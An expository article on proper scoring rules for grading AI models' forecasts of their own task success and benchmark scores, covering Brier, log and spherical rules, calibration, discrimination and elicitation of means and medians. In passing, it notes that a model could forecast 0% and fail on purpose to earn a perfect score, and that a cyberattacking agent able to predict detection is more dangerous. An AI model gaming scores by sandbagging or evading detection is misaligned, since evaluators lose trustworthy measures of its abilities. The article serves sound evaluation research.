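# Scoring rules for evaluating AI systems' forecasts about their own capabilities

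## What is being graded, and what a scoring rule does

A self-forecast is an AI system's forecast of its own result on a task or an evaluation. Before a run, an evaluator might describe a coding task to a language model and ask for its chance of completing it, then name a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with an agreed way of marking them) and ask what percentage it will score. Suppose the model gives itself an 80% chance of completing the task and predicts a benchmark score of 64%. It then fails the task and scores 51% on the benchmark. Forecasts of 60% and 30% would have been closer on the task but further off on the benchmark. A scoring rule is the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it determines how much each miss counts.

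*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces scoring rules to meteorology, where Brier in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. In 1956, John McCarthy first clearly stated the condition such a rule must meet.

Self-forecasts matter because people and systems act on them. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, points out that an agent's estimate of its own chances can determine how many turns it gets, how much effort it spends on reasoning, or whether a stronger model takes over. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models decide whether to accept work contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. At a success probability p, such a contract is worth 2p − 1 dollars, so accepting is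 profitable only above 50%. A model that puts its chance at 70% when the true figure is 40% will expect to gain 40 cents but lose 20 cents on average. Barkan, Black and Sourbut also note that an agent carrying out a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can tell in advance which steps would fail and expose it.

Forecasts also help people decide which evaluations to run. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers use them to choose benchmarks on which they expect a model to struggle, before anyone pays to build them. The forecaster need not be the model under test. In the "prediction evaluations" that GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes, an actor sees one set of a model's results, predicts another set, and receives a grade once the results are in. Statistical methods can also predict scores. *You Don't Need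 to Run Every Eval* (2026) infers benchmark scores for 84 models from their scores on other benchmarks, with a typical error of 7.6% for the median model. A model's forecast of its own results adds useful information for choosing evaluations only if it improves on estimates like these.

### Three forms of self-forecast

The simplest forecast is a probability of success. Barkan and colleagues asked models for this probability on each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately had the models attempt the tasks. The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is either 0 or 1. A model that reasons at length before answering can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before it states a probability, which is then no longer a forecast made in advance. The experimenters therefore turned that reasoning off for these tasks.

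A point forecast is a single number with no statement of uncertainty, such as "64 on this benchmark", so it doesn't show whether a result of 50 would surprise the forecaster. Park and colleagues collected point forecasts on a 0–100 scale, giving the forecasting model a description of each benchmark with its name removed. On results published in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed by about 15 points on average, while guessing the overall mean every time would have missed by 23. GPT-5 was forecasting the scores of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these were not self-forecasts, though the format is the same.

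The third form, a distribution or an interval, closes that gap. A distribution gives a probability to every possible score, while an interval gives the probability that the score will fall within a range, such as an 80% chance that it will be between 50 and 75. In *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) asked the model for a median and an 80% interval for each run's score on test cases it had never seen. The model made these forecasts after the run, when it had read the log of its own work, so it was predicting how well completed work would score, which is a different skill from judging a task by its description.

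An evaluator can derive the other forms of forecast from a full distribution, including the median and the chance of clearing any given threshold, but can't recover the distribution from the median alone.

### One run or the average of many

Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so an evaluator has to define what counts as the outcome. Suppose a model completes a task in 70% of its attempts. If the outcome is a single run, it will be 0 or 1, and a forecast of 70% will look wrong by 0.3 or 0.7 even though no better forecast was available. If the outcome is the success rate over many runs, the same forecast is almost exactly right.

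*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) takes the second approach. In one of its tasks, a model states how often its code for a given problem will call certain built-in functions, and the researchers compare the answer with the rate over independent samples. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stated 0.92 and the observed rate was 1 in 5. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the true rate is 0.7, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.2, so some of the apparent error in any single forecast comes from sampling.

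For benchmark scores, the choice mainly affects how wide a forecast interval should be. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 12 points, roughly in a bell curve. An 80% interval for one run then reaches about 15 points either side of the centre, while an interval for the average of eight runs reaches about 5. The OWE-Bench leaderboard averages eight runs per task, but the forecasts concern single runs, so anyone who graded them against the leaderboard figure would find the intervals too wide. Forecasts for one item can be similarly confused with forecasts for a whole test set. *PIE* (2025), a paper on predicting the quality of generated text, distinguishes research that predicts success on individual items from research that predicts a dataset's aggregate score. Good forecasts of the aggregate may be of little use for predicting the result on any one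 item.

### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

For a yes/no outcome, let p be the stated probability, q the probability that the forecaster really holds, and y the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the score is a penalty, so that lower is better, the main definitions take one line each:

- Scoring rule: a function S(p, y) that gives a number to forecast p when y happens.
- Expected score: S(p; q) = q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0), the average penalty for stating p if success has probability q.
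- Proper: S(q; q) ≤ S(p; q) for every p and q, so no other statement beats the honest one.
- Strictly proper: S(q; q) < S(p; q) whenever p ≠ q, so every other statement does worse.
- Bounded: S(p, y) ≤ M for some fixed M, whatever the forecast and the outcome.

The notation for the expected score follows *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), which studies forecasts whose users have goals unknown to the forecaster. If the score is a payoff, where higher is better, the inequalities reverse and "bounded" means that the payoff cannot fall below a fixed value. Waghmare and Ziegel warn readers to expect either convention.

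A plausible scoring rule can easily be improper. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives the example of a rule that scores a forecaster by the probability it gave to whatever happened. Suppose a model's real estimate of its chance of success is 70%. If it states p, it scores p when it succeeds and 1 − p when it fails, for an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4p. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.58 and stating 100% gives 0.70, so the model does best by stating 100%. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, removes this incentive. Its expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. The honest forecast still has a penalty because the task's outcome is uncertain.

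The same definitions apply when the forecast and the belief are distributions. A point forecast needs different treatment because a single number cannot represent a whole belief. A formula can at most reward the forecaster for reporting one feature of that belief, such as its median.

It is less clear what a language model's "belief" is than the algebra implies. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its choices, which they list as a limitation. But they also found that stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts a model accepted, which is some reason to treat it as something like a belief.

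Given enough data, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will score best under any strictly proper rule. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Since real forecasters are imperfect, an evaluator choosing between proper rules still has to decide which errors matter.

### Calibration and discrimination

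A scoring rule for probabilities combines at least two qualities that evaluators often want to measure separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and completes six. The table compares four sets of forecasts it might have made.

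| Forecasts | Mean forecast minus success rate | Calibration error | AUROC | Contract profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 points | 0 | 0.50 | $2 |
| 90% on the six it completes, 70% on the four it fails | +22 points | 3.4 | 1.00 | $2 |
| 90% on five, 30% on five; it completes three of each five | 0 points | 3.0 | 0.50 | $1 |
| 80% on five, of which it completes four; 40% on five, of which it completes two | 0 points | 0 | 0.71 | $3 |

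The first column of figures is the usual measure of overconfidence. Kleinberg and colleagues define the calibration error as a sum over the probabilities that the forecaster used. Each probability is multiplied by the number of tasks that received it, and the absolute difference between that product and the number of successes among those tasks is added to the sum. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The profit is what a model would earn under the one-dollar contracts described above if it accepted every task it rated over 50%.

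Stating 60% for every task is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between tasks. The forecasts of 90% and 70% sort the tasks perfectly, but all of them are above the 50% threshold, so the model also attempts the four tasks it fails. An evaluator who noticed this could raise the threshold to 80% and collect $6. If forecasts lack discrimination, changing the threshold doesn't help, because no threshold separates the good tasks from the bad. Average overconfidence is a weak test by itself, since it is zero for the 90%/30% forecasts because errors in opposite directions cancel.

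Calibration error can change sharply when forecasts change only slightly. If the ten forecasts of 60% were ten slightly different numbers close to 60%, each would form a group of one, and the error would rise from 0 to about 4.8. Kleinberg and colleagues mention this as a known defect. The common remedy is to group nearby forecasts into bins before comparing them with observed frequencies.

### Bounded scores and flattening scores

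If a benchmark is scored from 0 to 100 and forecasts must stay on that scale, any penalty has an upper limit. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and result, can never exceed 100. Within that limit, each extra point of error adds one point to the penalty, so increasing the error from 30 to 80 adds 50 points, the same as increasing it from 0 to 50.

A flattening score hardly changes once the error is large. The exponential payoff exp(−|x − y|/c), for a forecast x, a result y and a tolerance c of 10 points, falls from 1 to 0.37 over the first 10 points of error, but by only 0.05 between 30 points and 80. *SciGame* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to discover the laws of simulated worlds, also uses a flattening score. It divides each prediction error by a tolerance, averages the results and scores 1/(1 + average). Raising the average error from zero to one tolerance lowers the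 score from 1 to 0.5, while raising it from nine tolerances to nineteen lowers the score from 0.1 to 0.05. Both formulas are also bounded, which may be why people confuse the two properties.

A scoring rule can also dampen large misses without capping the penalty. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on company data, collects a median and an 80% interval and applies an inverse hyperbolic sine to both forecast and outcome before comparing them. The transformed scale is nearly linear within one standard deviation of a reference value and grows like a logarithm beyond it. If the outcome is at the reference value, a forecast 10 standard deviations away has an error of 3.0 units, one 20 away has an error of 3.7, and one 40 away has an error of 4.4. Each doubling of the distance adds about 0.7, so each further standard deviation adds less than the one before. The log score for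 probabilities is also unbounded, but its penalty rises ever more steeply as the forecast approaches certainty in something false.

*Argo-Bench* bounds its scores with a separate floor. A perfect forecast earns 100, and the evaluators cut off the score for a forecasting task at −200, so one disastrous forecast can cancel out at most two perfect ones. Because the transformation leaves the order of values unchanged, the score is proper before the cut-off, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its real median and interval. The paper describes the floor as the "one improper element". Below −200, a worse forecast doesn't lower the score any further, so a forecaster that expects to land there has no reason to limit the damage.

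## Scoring a stated probability of success

An evaluator can use any of four well-known formulas to score a model's stated probability p of completing a task. The table gives the score that each formula assigns to p. The last two columns return to the earlier example of a model that believes its chance is 70%, and show the score it should expect for stating 70% or 100%.

| Rule | Score if the task succeeds | Score if the task fails | Expected, stating 70% | Expected, stating 100% |
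|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (payoff) | p | 1 − p | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Brier (penalty) | (1 − p)² | p² | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Log (penalty) | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) | 0.61 | infinite |
| Spherical (payoff) | p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) | (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Reporting the probability it believes gives a system its best expected score under the Brier, log and spherical rules, but not under the linear rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) reject the linear rule "despite its intuitive appeal". Their version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for success and failure, so its scores are double those of the version that counts only the error for success. Anyone comparing published Brier scores needs to check which version each paper used.

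The linear payoff equals one minus the absolute error |y − p|, so grading probabilities by absolute error has the same defect. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) considers a forecaster who believes the probability of success is 60% but is tempted to announce 65%. The exaggeration lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 under absolute error, but raises it from 0.24 to 0.2425 under squared error.

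The algebra behind this is short. A forecaster who believes q and states p has an expected Brier penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The stated probability p has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that among penalties of the form |y − p| raised to a power, only the square is proper. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of success does best by stating 84% if the exponent is 1.5, and 60% if it is 3.

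### A score as a sum over decisions

The Brier, log and spherical formulas all come from one construction, which starts from the decisions that people make with forecasts.

Suppose a scheduler lets a model attempt a task only if the model's stated chance of success is above some threshold t. The penalty is t if the model attempts the task and fails, and 1 − t if the scheduler turns down a task the model would have completed. If the model's actual chance of success is q, the expected penalty is (1 − q)t for attempting the task and q(1 − t) for skipping it, so attempting has the lower expected penalty exactly when q is above t. The one-dollar contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered correspond to a threshold of 50%. A contract that paid $1 for a success and cost $4 for a failure would have a threshold of 80%.

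A scoring rule based on a single threshold is crude. If the threshold is 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same decision and so get the same score. The rule is proper, because an honest forecast always falls on the right side of the threshold, but it isn't strictly proper.

A finer rule adds up the charges over every threshold between 0 and 1, giving each a weight w(t) that is never negative. If the task succeeds, the forecast was too low for all the thresholds above p. If the task fails, it was too high for all the thresholds below p. The two penalties are therefore:

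- If the task succeeds: L1(p) = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t)·w(t) dt
- If the task fails: L0(p) = ∫ from 0 to p of t·w(t) dt

An honest forecast minimises the expected penalty at each threshold, so it also minimises the weighted sum, whatever the weights are. In Buja and colleagues' formulation, the expected penalty changes at the rate (p − q)·w(p) as the stated probability p rises, so the penalty falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. If the weight is positive on every interval, the minimum is unique and the rule is strictly proper. Conversely, Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper rule for yes/no outcomes has this form, so choosing a proper rule amounts to deciding how much weight to give each threshold.

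A constant weight of w(t) = 2 treats all thresholds alike and gives the Brier score, because the integrals equal (1 − p)² and p². *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) uses a weight of 1 instead, which gives half the Brier score. Multiplying the weights by a constant rescales the scores without changing their order.

The weight w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score. In L1 the factor 1 − t cancels and leaves the integral of 1/t, which is −ln p. In L0 the factor t cancels and the integral is −ln(1 − p). This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 99% and about a million at 99.9999%. The spherical rule has the weight (t² + (1 − t)²) to the power −3/2, which peaks at 2.8 at 50% and falls to 1 at either end.

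The weights also determine how much a dishonest forecast adds to the expected penalty. If a model's actual estimate is 70% but its stated forecast is 90%, the forecast leads to the wrong decision only at thresholds between those two numbers. The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty and 0.15 to the expected log penalty. The log increase is larger because the log score gives those thresholds more weight.

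Since each charge depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls, an evaluator can estimate the score without seeing the forecast itself. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) does this using only yes/no comparisons against a threshold, though the estimate is noisier. For the Brier score, an evaluator could draw t at random between 0 and 1, offer the model a task on terms that break even if its probability of success is t, run the task whatever the model decides, and double the resulting charge. The average over many tasks approaches the Brier score of whatever probabilities guide the model's choices. This would be useful where a model's stated confidence may differ from the confidence it acts on.

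### Confident misses

A model that forecasts a 99% chance of success and then fails receives a Brier penalty of 0.980. If it had forecast 99.9999%, the penalty would have been 1.000. Under the log score, the penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. The two forecasts are far apart as odds, at 99 to 1 versus about a million to 1. The Brier score hardly separates them because it weights all thresholds equally and very few lie between 0.99 and 1.

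The two rules also differ when penalties are averaged over tasks. Suppose a model completes 99 of 100 tasks. Its average log penalty is 0.056 if it stated 99% for every task and 0.138 if it stated 99.9999%. The corresponding Brier averages are 0.0099 and 0.0100.

Whether the difference between 99% and 99.9999% matters depends on how the forecasts are used. A scheduler that hands a task to a stronger model whenever the forecast is below 80% will treat the two identically. But suppose an agent is about to take a step it can't undo, and failure would do 10,000 times as much harm as success would do good. The break-even probability is then about 99.99%, so the agent should hold back at 99% and proceed at 99.9999%. The log score suits cases like this one, while the Brier score suits an evaluator who has no reason to single out extreme thresholds.

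Specialists disagree about the log score's severity. Merkle and Steyvers cite Johnstone, who considers it an advantage because the penalties match the losses of a gambler with logarithmic utility for wealth. They also cite Selten, who objects that a single wrong forecast of 0% or 100% makes a forecaster's average penalty permanently infinite. Language models sometimes output 100%, so an evaluator using the log score needs a policy for such forecasts. Restricting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% limits the penalty to 6.9.

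Capping the penalty is a worse solution than restricting the forecasts. Suppose an evaluator records any log penalty above 2.3 as 2.3, which is the penalty for failing after a forecast of 90%. A model that believes it has a 90% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.33 if it states 90%. If it states 100%, its penalty is zero when it succeeds and 2.3 in the one case in ten when it fails, so its expected penalty falls to 0.23. The cap removes the extra penalty for overclaiming on failed tasks but keeps the reward for overclaiming on successful ones. Restricting the forecasts avoids this because a model at the limit can't lower its penalty on successful tasks by stating a higher probability.

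### A proper rule that flattens

A scoring rule can have nearly equal penalties for large misses and still be proper, even though the capped log score is improper. In the threshold construction, as the stated probability p rises, the penalty for failure grows at the rate p·w(p), while the penalty for success shrinks at the rate (1 − p)·w(p). If the weight w(p) is close to zero near 0% and 100%, both penalties level off there together, which preserves the balance that makes honesty optimal.

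Buja and colleagues introduced a convenient family of weights for this purpose, proportional to t^(α − 1)·(1 − t)^(β − 1), the shape of a Beta distribution. Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting them to 0 gives the log score. As α and β increase together, the weight concentrates around 50%, until all that matters about the forecast is which side of 50% it is on. With α = β = 8, about 97% of the weight lies between thresholds of 25% and 75%.

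The table gives the penalties for a task that fails. The Beta(8,8) column is scaled so that its maximum is 1, the same as the Brier score's.

| Stated chance of success | Brier | Log | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.9999 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 1.0000 |
| 99.9999% | 1.000 | 13.82 | 1.0000 |

The Beta(8,8) penalty is nearly flat above 90%, but the rule is still strictly proper because its weight is positive at every threshold between 0 and 1.

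Concentrating the weight around a threshold weakens the incentive to report honestly. Under a Beta(8,8) weight, a model whose belief is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.296 if it reports 70% and 0.300 if it reports 100%. The difference is 0.004, compared with 0.09 under the Brier score. At a belief of 90%, reporting 100% raises the expected penalty by less than a millionth of the maximum penalty. Merkle and Steyvers call such rules "practically non-strict". Their example is a Beta(30,90) weight, concentrated around a threshold of 25%, under which a forecaster who always reports 85% and another who always reports 50% would receive almost identical scores. Strict propriety guarantees that honest reports have the best expected score, but their advantage may be too small to detect in a real set of results.

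Uneven weights are useful when the evaluator knows which decisions the forecasts will inform. Merkle and Steyvers suggest setting α/(α + β) to the threshold that matters and making α + β larger the more certain the evaluator is about it. For the scheduler with an 80% cut-off, Beta(8,2) would allow for some doubt about the cut-off and Beta(80,20) for very little. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) offers a simpler option, with versions of the Brier and log scores that average only over a chosen interval of thresholds. These scores treat any forecast outside the interval as if it were at the nearest edge, so they aren't strictly proper across the whole range.

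### What a Brier score is made of

A single Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the tasks. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy with showing in 1973 how to separate them. The evaluator groups tasks by the probability that the model stated. For group k, let p_k be that probability, a_k the share of all tasks in the group, and r_k the group's success rate. Let r be the success rate overall. Then the average Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus base difficulty, where:

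- Miscalibration is Σ a_k(p_k − r_k)², the average squared gap between what the model stated and what happened.
- Discrimination is Σ a_k(r_k − r)², which measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate.
- Base difficulty is r(1 − r), the score for stating the overall success rate on every task.

Meteorologists call these reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The proof applies the identity from the start of this section to each group, with the group's success rate r_k in place of the forecaster's belief. The average penalty within a group is then (p_k − r_k)² + r_k(1 − r_k). Averaging r_k(1 − r_k) over the groups gives the base difficulty minus the discrimination.

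The earlier example of ten tasks, six of them completed, has a base difficulty of 0.24. The four sets of forecasts split as follows.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% on the six it completes, 70% on the four it fails | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.202 |
| 90% on five, 30% on five; it completes three of each five | 0.090 | 0 | 0.330 |
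| 80% on five, of which it completes four; 40% on five, of which it completes two | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

The 90%/70% and 80%/40% forecasts have almost the same Brier score for opposite reasons. The 90%/70% forecasts have the highest discrimination possible here, so their penalty comes only from miscalibration. An evaluator who learned to read 90% as "will succeed" and 70% as "will fail" could reduce that penalty to zero, provided the pattern held on new tasks. The 80%/40% forecasts have no miscalibration to correct, so improving them would take better knowledge of which tasks the model can do. The 90%/30% forecasts are worse than useless by the test in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, which requires discrimination to exceed miscalibration, and forecasting the model's overall success rate for every task would have scored better.

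Base difficulty makes raw Brier scores hard to compare across models. A model that completes 95% of its tasks can score 0.0475 by stating 95% every time, while a model that completes half of them scores 0.25 by stating 50% every time. Dividing by the base difficulty would adjust for this, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes base difficulty as the part that a forecaster can't alter. That holds for people forecasting world events but not for models forecasting their own success, since a model could state 0% and then fail on purpose to get a perfect score.

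The split is exact only if tasks in the same group received the same forecast. Binning nearby forecasts makes it approximate, and the results then depend on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted stated probabilities against observed frequencies for one set of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins. To avoid choosing bins, they use an algorithm that puts the forecasts in order and merges neighbouring groups wherever the group with the higher forecast had the lower success rate. Each group's success rate then becomes its recalibrated forecast.

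This method extends the split to any proper rule, including the log score. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecasts improves their average score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than always forecasting the overall success rate.

Calibration depends much less on the choice of rule than discrimination does. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that if miscalibration under the Brier score shrinks to zero, it also does so under every other bounded proper rule. Discrimination has no such guarantee, and they construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters where one does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score. For well-calibrated models, the choice of rule therefore mostly determines which distinctions between tasks earn credit.

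### People forecasting GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game that shows how the log score behaves with real forecasters. Players gave the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4 would correctly answer each of a series of questions, from naming the capital of France to finding the best move in tic-tac-toe. The questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently.

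The game graded players by their average log penalty. Answering 50% every time guarantees a penalty of 0.69. Carlini's results page lists the other players' average penalty on each of 28 questions, and it is above 0.69 on 26 of them. The mean over all 28 is 1.40, about twice the penalty for always answering 50%.

A few confident misses can dominate a log average, so these averages don't show that most players did worse than answering 50% would have. Suppose ten people forecast a task that GPT-4 fails. Nine state 20%, for a penalty of 0.22 each, and one states 99.9999%, for a penalty of 13.8. The average penalty is 1.58, although nine of the ten did better than the 0.69 for answering 50%. The average Brier score for all ten would be 0.136, below the 0.25 for answering 50%. The median penalty, or the share of players with penalties below 0.69, would describe the typical player better.

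Carlini also told players how they would have ranked if they had been better calibrated. An overconfident player could learn that less extreme probabilities would have improved their score, even if they hadn't changed their minds about which questions GPT-4 would get right.

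## Scoring a forecast benchmark result: single numbers, intervals and distributions

Suppose a model has to forecast its percentage score on a benchmark that takes a long time to run. It assigns a 45% chance to the run breaking down early and leaving it with a score of 10, a 30% chance to a score of 60, and a 25% chance to a score of 70. Breakdowns are common enough that forecasters need to allow for them. In *MLE-World* (2026), researchers trained a language model to predict the output of machine-learning programs. They kept failed runs in the training data because a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs.

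If the model can give only one number, the best choice depends on how the evaluator will score it. The model's probability distribution has a mean of 40, a median of 60 and a most likely result of 10. The table gives the expected penalty under that distribution for four possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Chance of missing by more than 1 point | Chance of missing by more than 5 points | Absolute percentage error |
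|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,650 | 30 | 55% | 55% | 46% |
| 40 | 750 | 27 | 100% | 100% | 156% |
| 60 | 1,150 | 25 | 70% | 70% | 229% |
| 65 | 1,375 | 27.5 | 100% | 45% | 252% |

Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean, 40, even though the model assigns zero probability to a score of 40. The expected penalty for stating x is 750 + (x − 40)², where 750 is the variance of the model's probability distribution, so the penalty is lowest at x = 40.

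Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median. Raising a forecast by one point adds a point of error if the result is lower and removes one if the result is higher. Between 10 and 60, the model's forecast distribution gives a 45% chance of a lower result and a 55% chance of a higher one, so raising the forecast reduces the expected error until it reaches the median, 60. Beyond 60, the chance of a lower result is 75%, so raising the forecast further increases the expected error.

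A hit-or-miss score counts only whether the result fell within a set distance of the forecast, so the best forecast is the middle of the window that holds the most probability. With a window of one point either side, the best forecast is 10, the most likely result. With five points either side, it is 65, which covers both 60 and 70 and has a 55% chance of a hit. The exponential payoff works similarly, except that credit falls gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of a window.

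Absolute percentage error divides the size of the miss by the result. A forecast of 60 is 500% too high if the result is 10, while a forecast of 10 is only 83% too low if the result is 60. If the two results are equally likely, the best forecast is 10, and in general this measure favours low forecasts.

### Naming the score or the quantity

A score elicits a quantity, such as the mean, if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating that quantity. Squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median. This property is the single-number counterpart of strict propriety for probabilities.

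An evaluator who scores forecasts of the mean by absolute error, which rewards forecasts of the median, can rank an expert below someone who knows nothing. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always stated the true mean for the next day. Another stated 0.05 every day. The expert had a lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96), because the prices were so skewed that each day's median was less than half its mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who stated medians had an absolute error of 0.86.

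Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either announce the score in advance, so that forecasters can work out the best number to state, or name the quantity they want and use a score that elicits it. If they plan to use several scores that elicit different quantities, they should let forecasters submit a separate number for each. For language models, naming the quantity seems safer, because a model told only the score also has to work out which number is optimal under it. A model that gets this wrong will look like a poor forecaster even if its beliefs are sound.

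In a forecasting competition on armed conflict, entrants predicted changes in monthly deaths from state-based violence in Africa, on a logarithmic scale. The organisers had announced squared error as the criterion but also applied a new score that combined absolute error with a penalty for predicting a change in the wrong direction. On the new score, a model that always predicted no change beat every entry. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, traced this to the new score's incentives, which often favour forecasts much closer to zero than the forecaster's own mean or median. Most entrants had instead tuned their models for squared error.

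To test the explanation, Bracher and colleagues built a simple forecast distribution from the latest nine months of data and took two numbers from it. The mean beat the no-change model on squared error (0.575 versus 0.800) but lost to it on the new score (0.382 versus 0.374). The number from the same distribution that was optimal under the new score beat the no-change model on that score, with 0.363.

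*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) acknowledges that it is rarely obvious which quantity to ask for. The choice depends on how the evaluator will use the answer. For example, the expected total across several benchmarks is the sum of the means, not the medians. If a model held the 10/60/70 belief about each of ten benchmarks, its expected total would be 400, but its medians would add up to 600.

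### A prompt that names the median

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of naming the quantity to be forecast. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol had to predict how much a proposed change would improve the training of another, smaller language model. The prompt asks for the conditional median of the gain, explains how the experimenters calculate the gain, and gives the sign convention. It also specifies that the forecast concerns a single run and is "not an average or median across seeds or repeated runs", nor a best case or a confidence score, so the model has little to guess about what the number means. GPT-6-sol was not forecasting its own results, but the prompt would carry over easily to self-forecasts.

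The evaluation matched the prompt less closely, because Lin and colleagues judged the forecasts mainly by whether they ranked proposals correctly. The forecasts ordered 61% to 69% of pairs correctly when the researchers kept giving the forecaster new experimental results. A forecaster could do well on that test even if every number it stated was far too high. In a companion study, *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also told the forecasting model to state the median gain, but they scored its numbers by mean absolute error, which elicits the median. Giving the forecaster records of earlier experiments reduced that error in all five settings where the records came from the same kind of experiment. In one of these, which involved training a small model on competition mathematics, the error fell from 1.58 to 0.91 percentage points.

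The median may still be the wrong quantity for Lin and colleagues, who used the predictions as rewards to train a model to propose changes with a high average gain. Suppose one proposal has the 10/60/70 distribution and another is certain to produce 50. The first has the higher median, 60, but its mean is only 40. Rewarding high medians would favour the first proposal despite its 45% chance of a breakdown.

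### Why no score elicits the mode in general

Asking a model for its most likely score means asking for the mode. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) notes that if there are only finitely many possible results, an evaluator can elicit the mode by giving a penalty of 1 for anything but an exact match. A benchmark of 200 questions has 201 possible scores, so the method would work there in principle, but the evaluator would learn little about the forecaster. If the score varies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, even the most likely result has a probability below 2%, so a perfect forecaster would miss on at least 98% of runs.

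For quantities that vary continuously, such as running time, no score always makes the mode (the peak of the forecaster's probability density) the uniquely best number to report. Heinrich proved this in 2014 for the class of all probability densities, settling a question Gneiting had left open. His proof relied on contrived-looking densities with a tall peak that holds almost no probability. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves that the result holds even if every density is continuous and has only one peak.

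The argument starts by supposing that some score does elicit the mode. Take a density that is almost flat over an interval but rises very slightly at one value, a. Stating a must have a better expected score than stating some other value b in the interval. If the rise moves to b, stating b must be better. The rise can be as small as one likes, so in the limit, when the density is flat, a and b must have equal expected scores. This must hold on every interval that contains both values, so the score can't depend on the forecast, except for a negligible set of results, and therefore can't elicit anything.

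Asking for other quantities and calculating the mode from them doesn't work either. An evaluator can do this for the variance, which can't be elicited directly but can be calculated from the mean and the mean of the squares, both of which can. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) proves that no fixed number of well-behaved quantities like these is enough to recover the mode.

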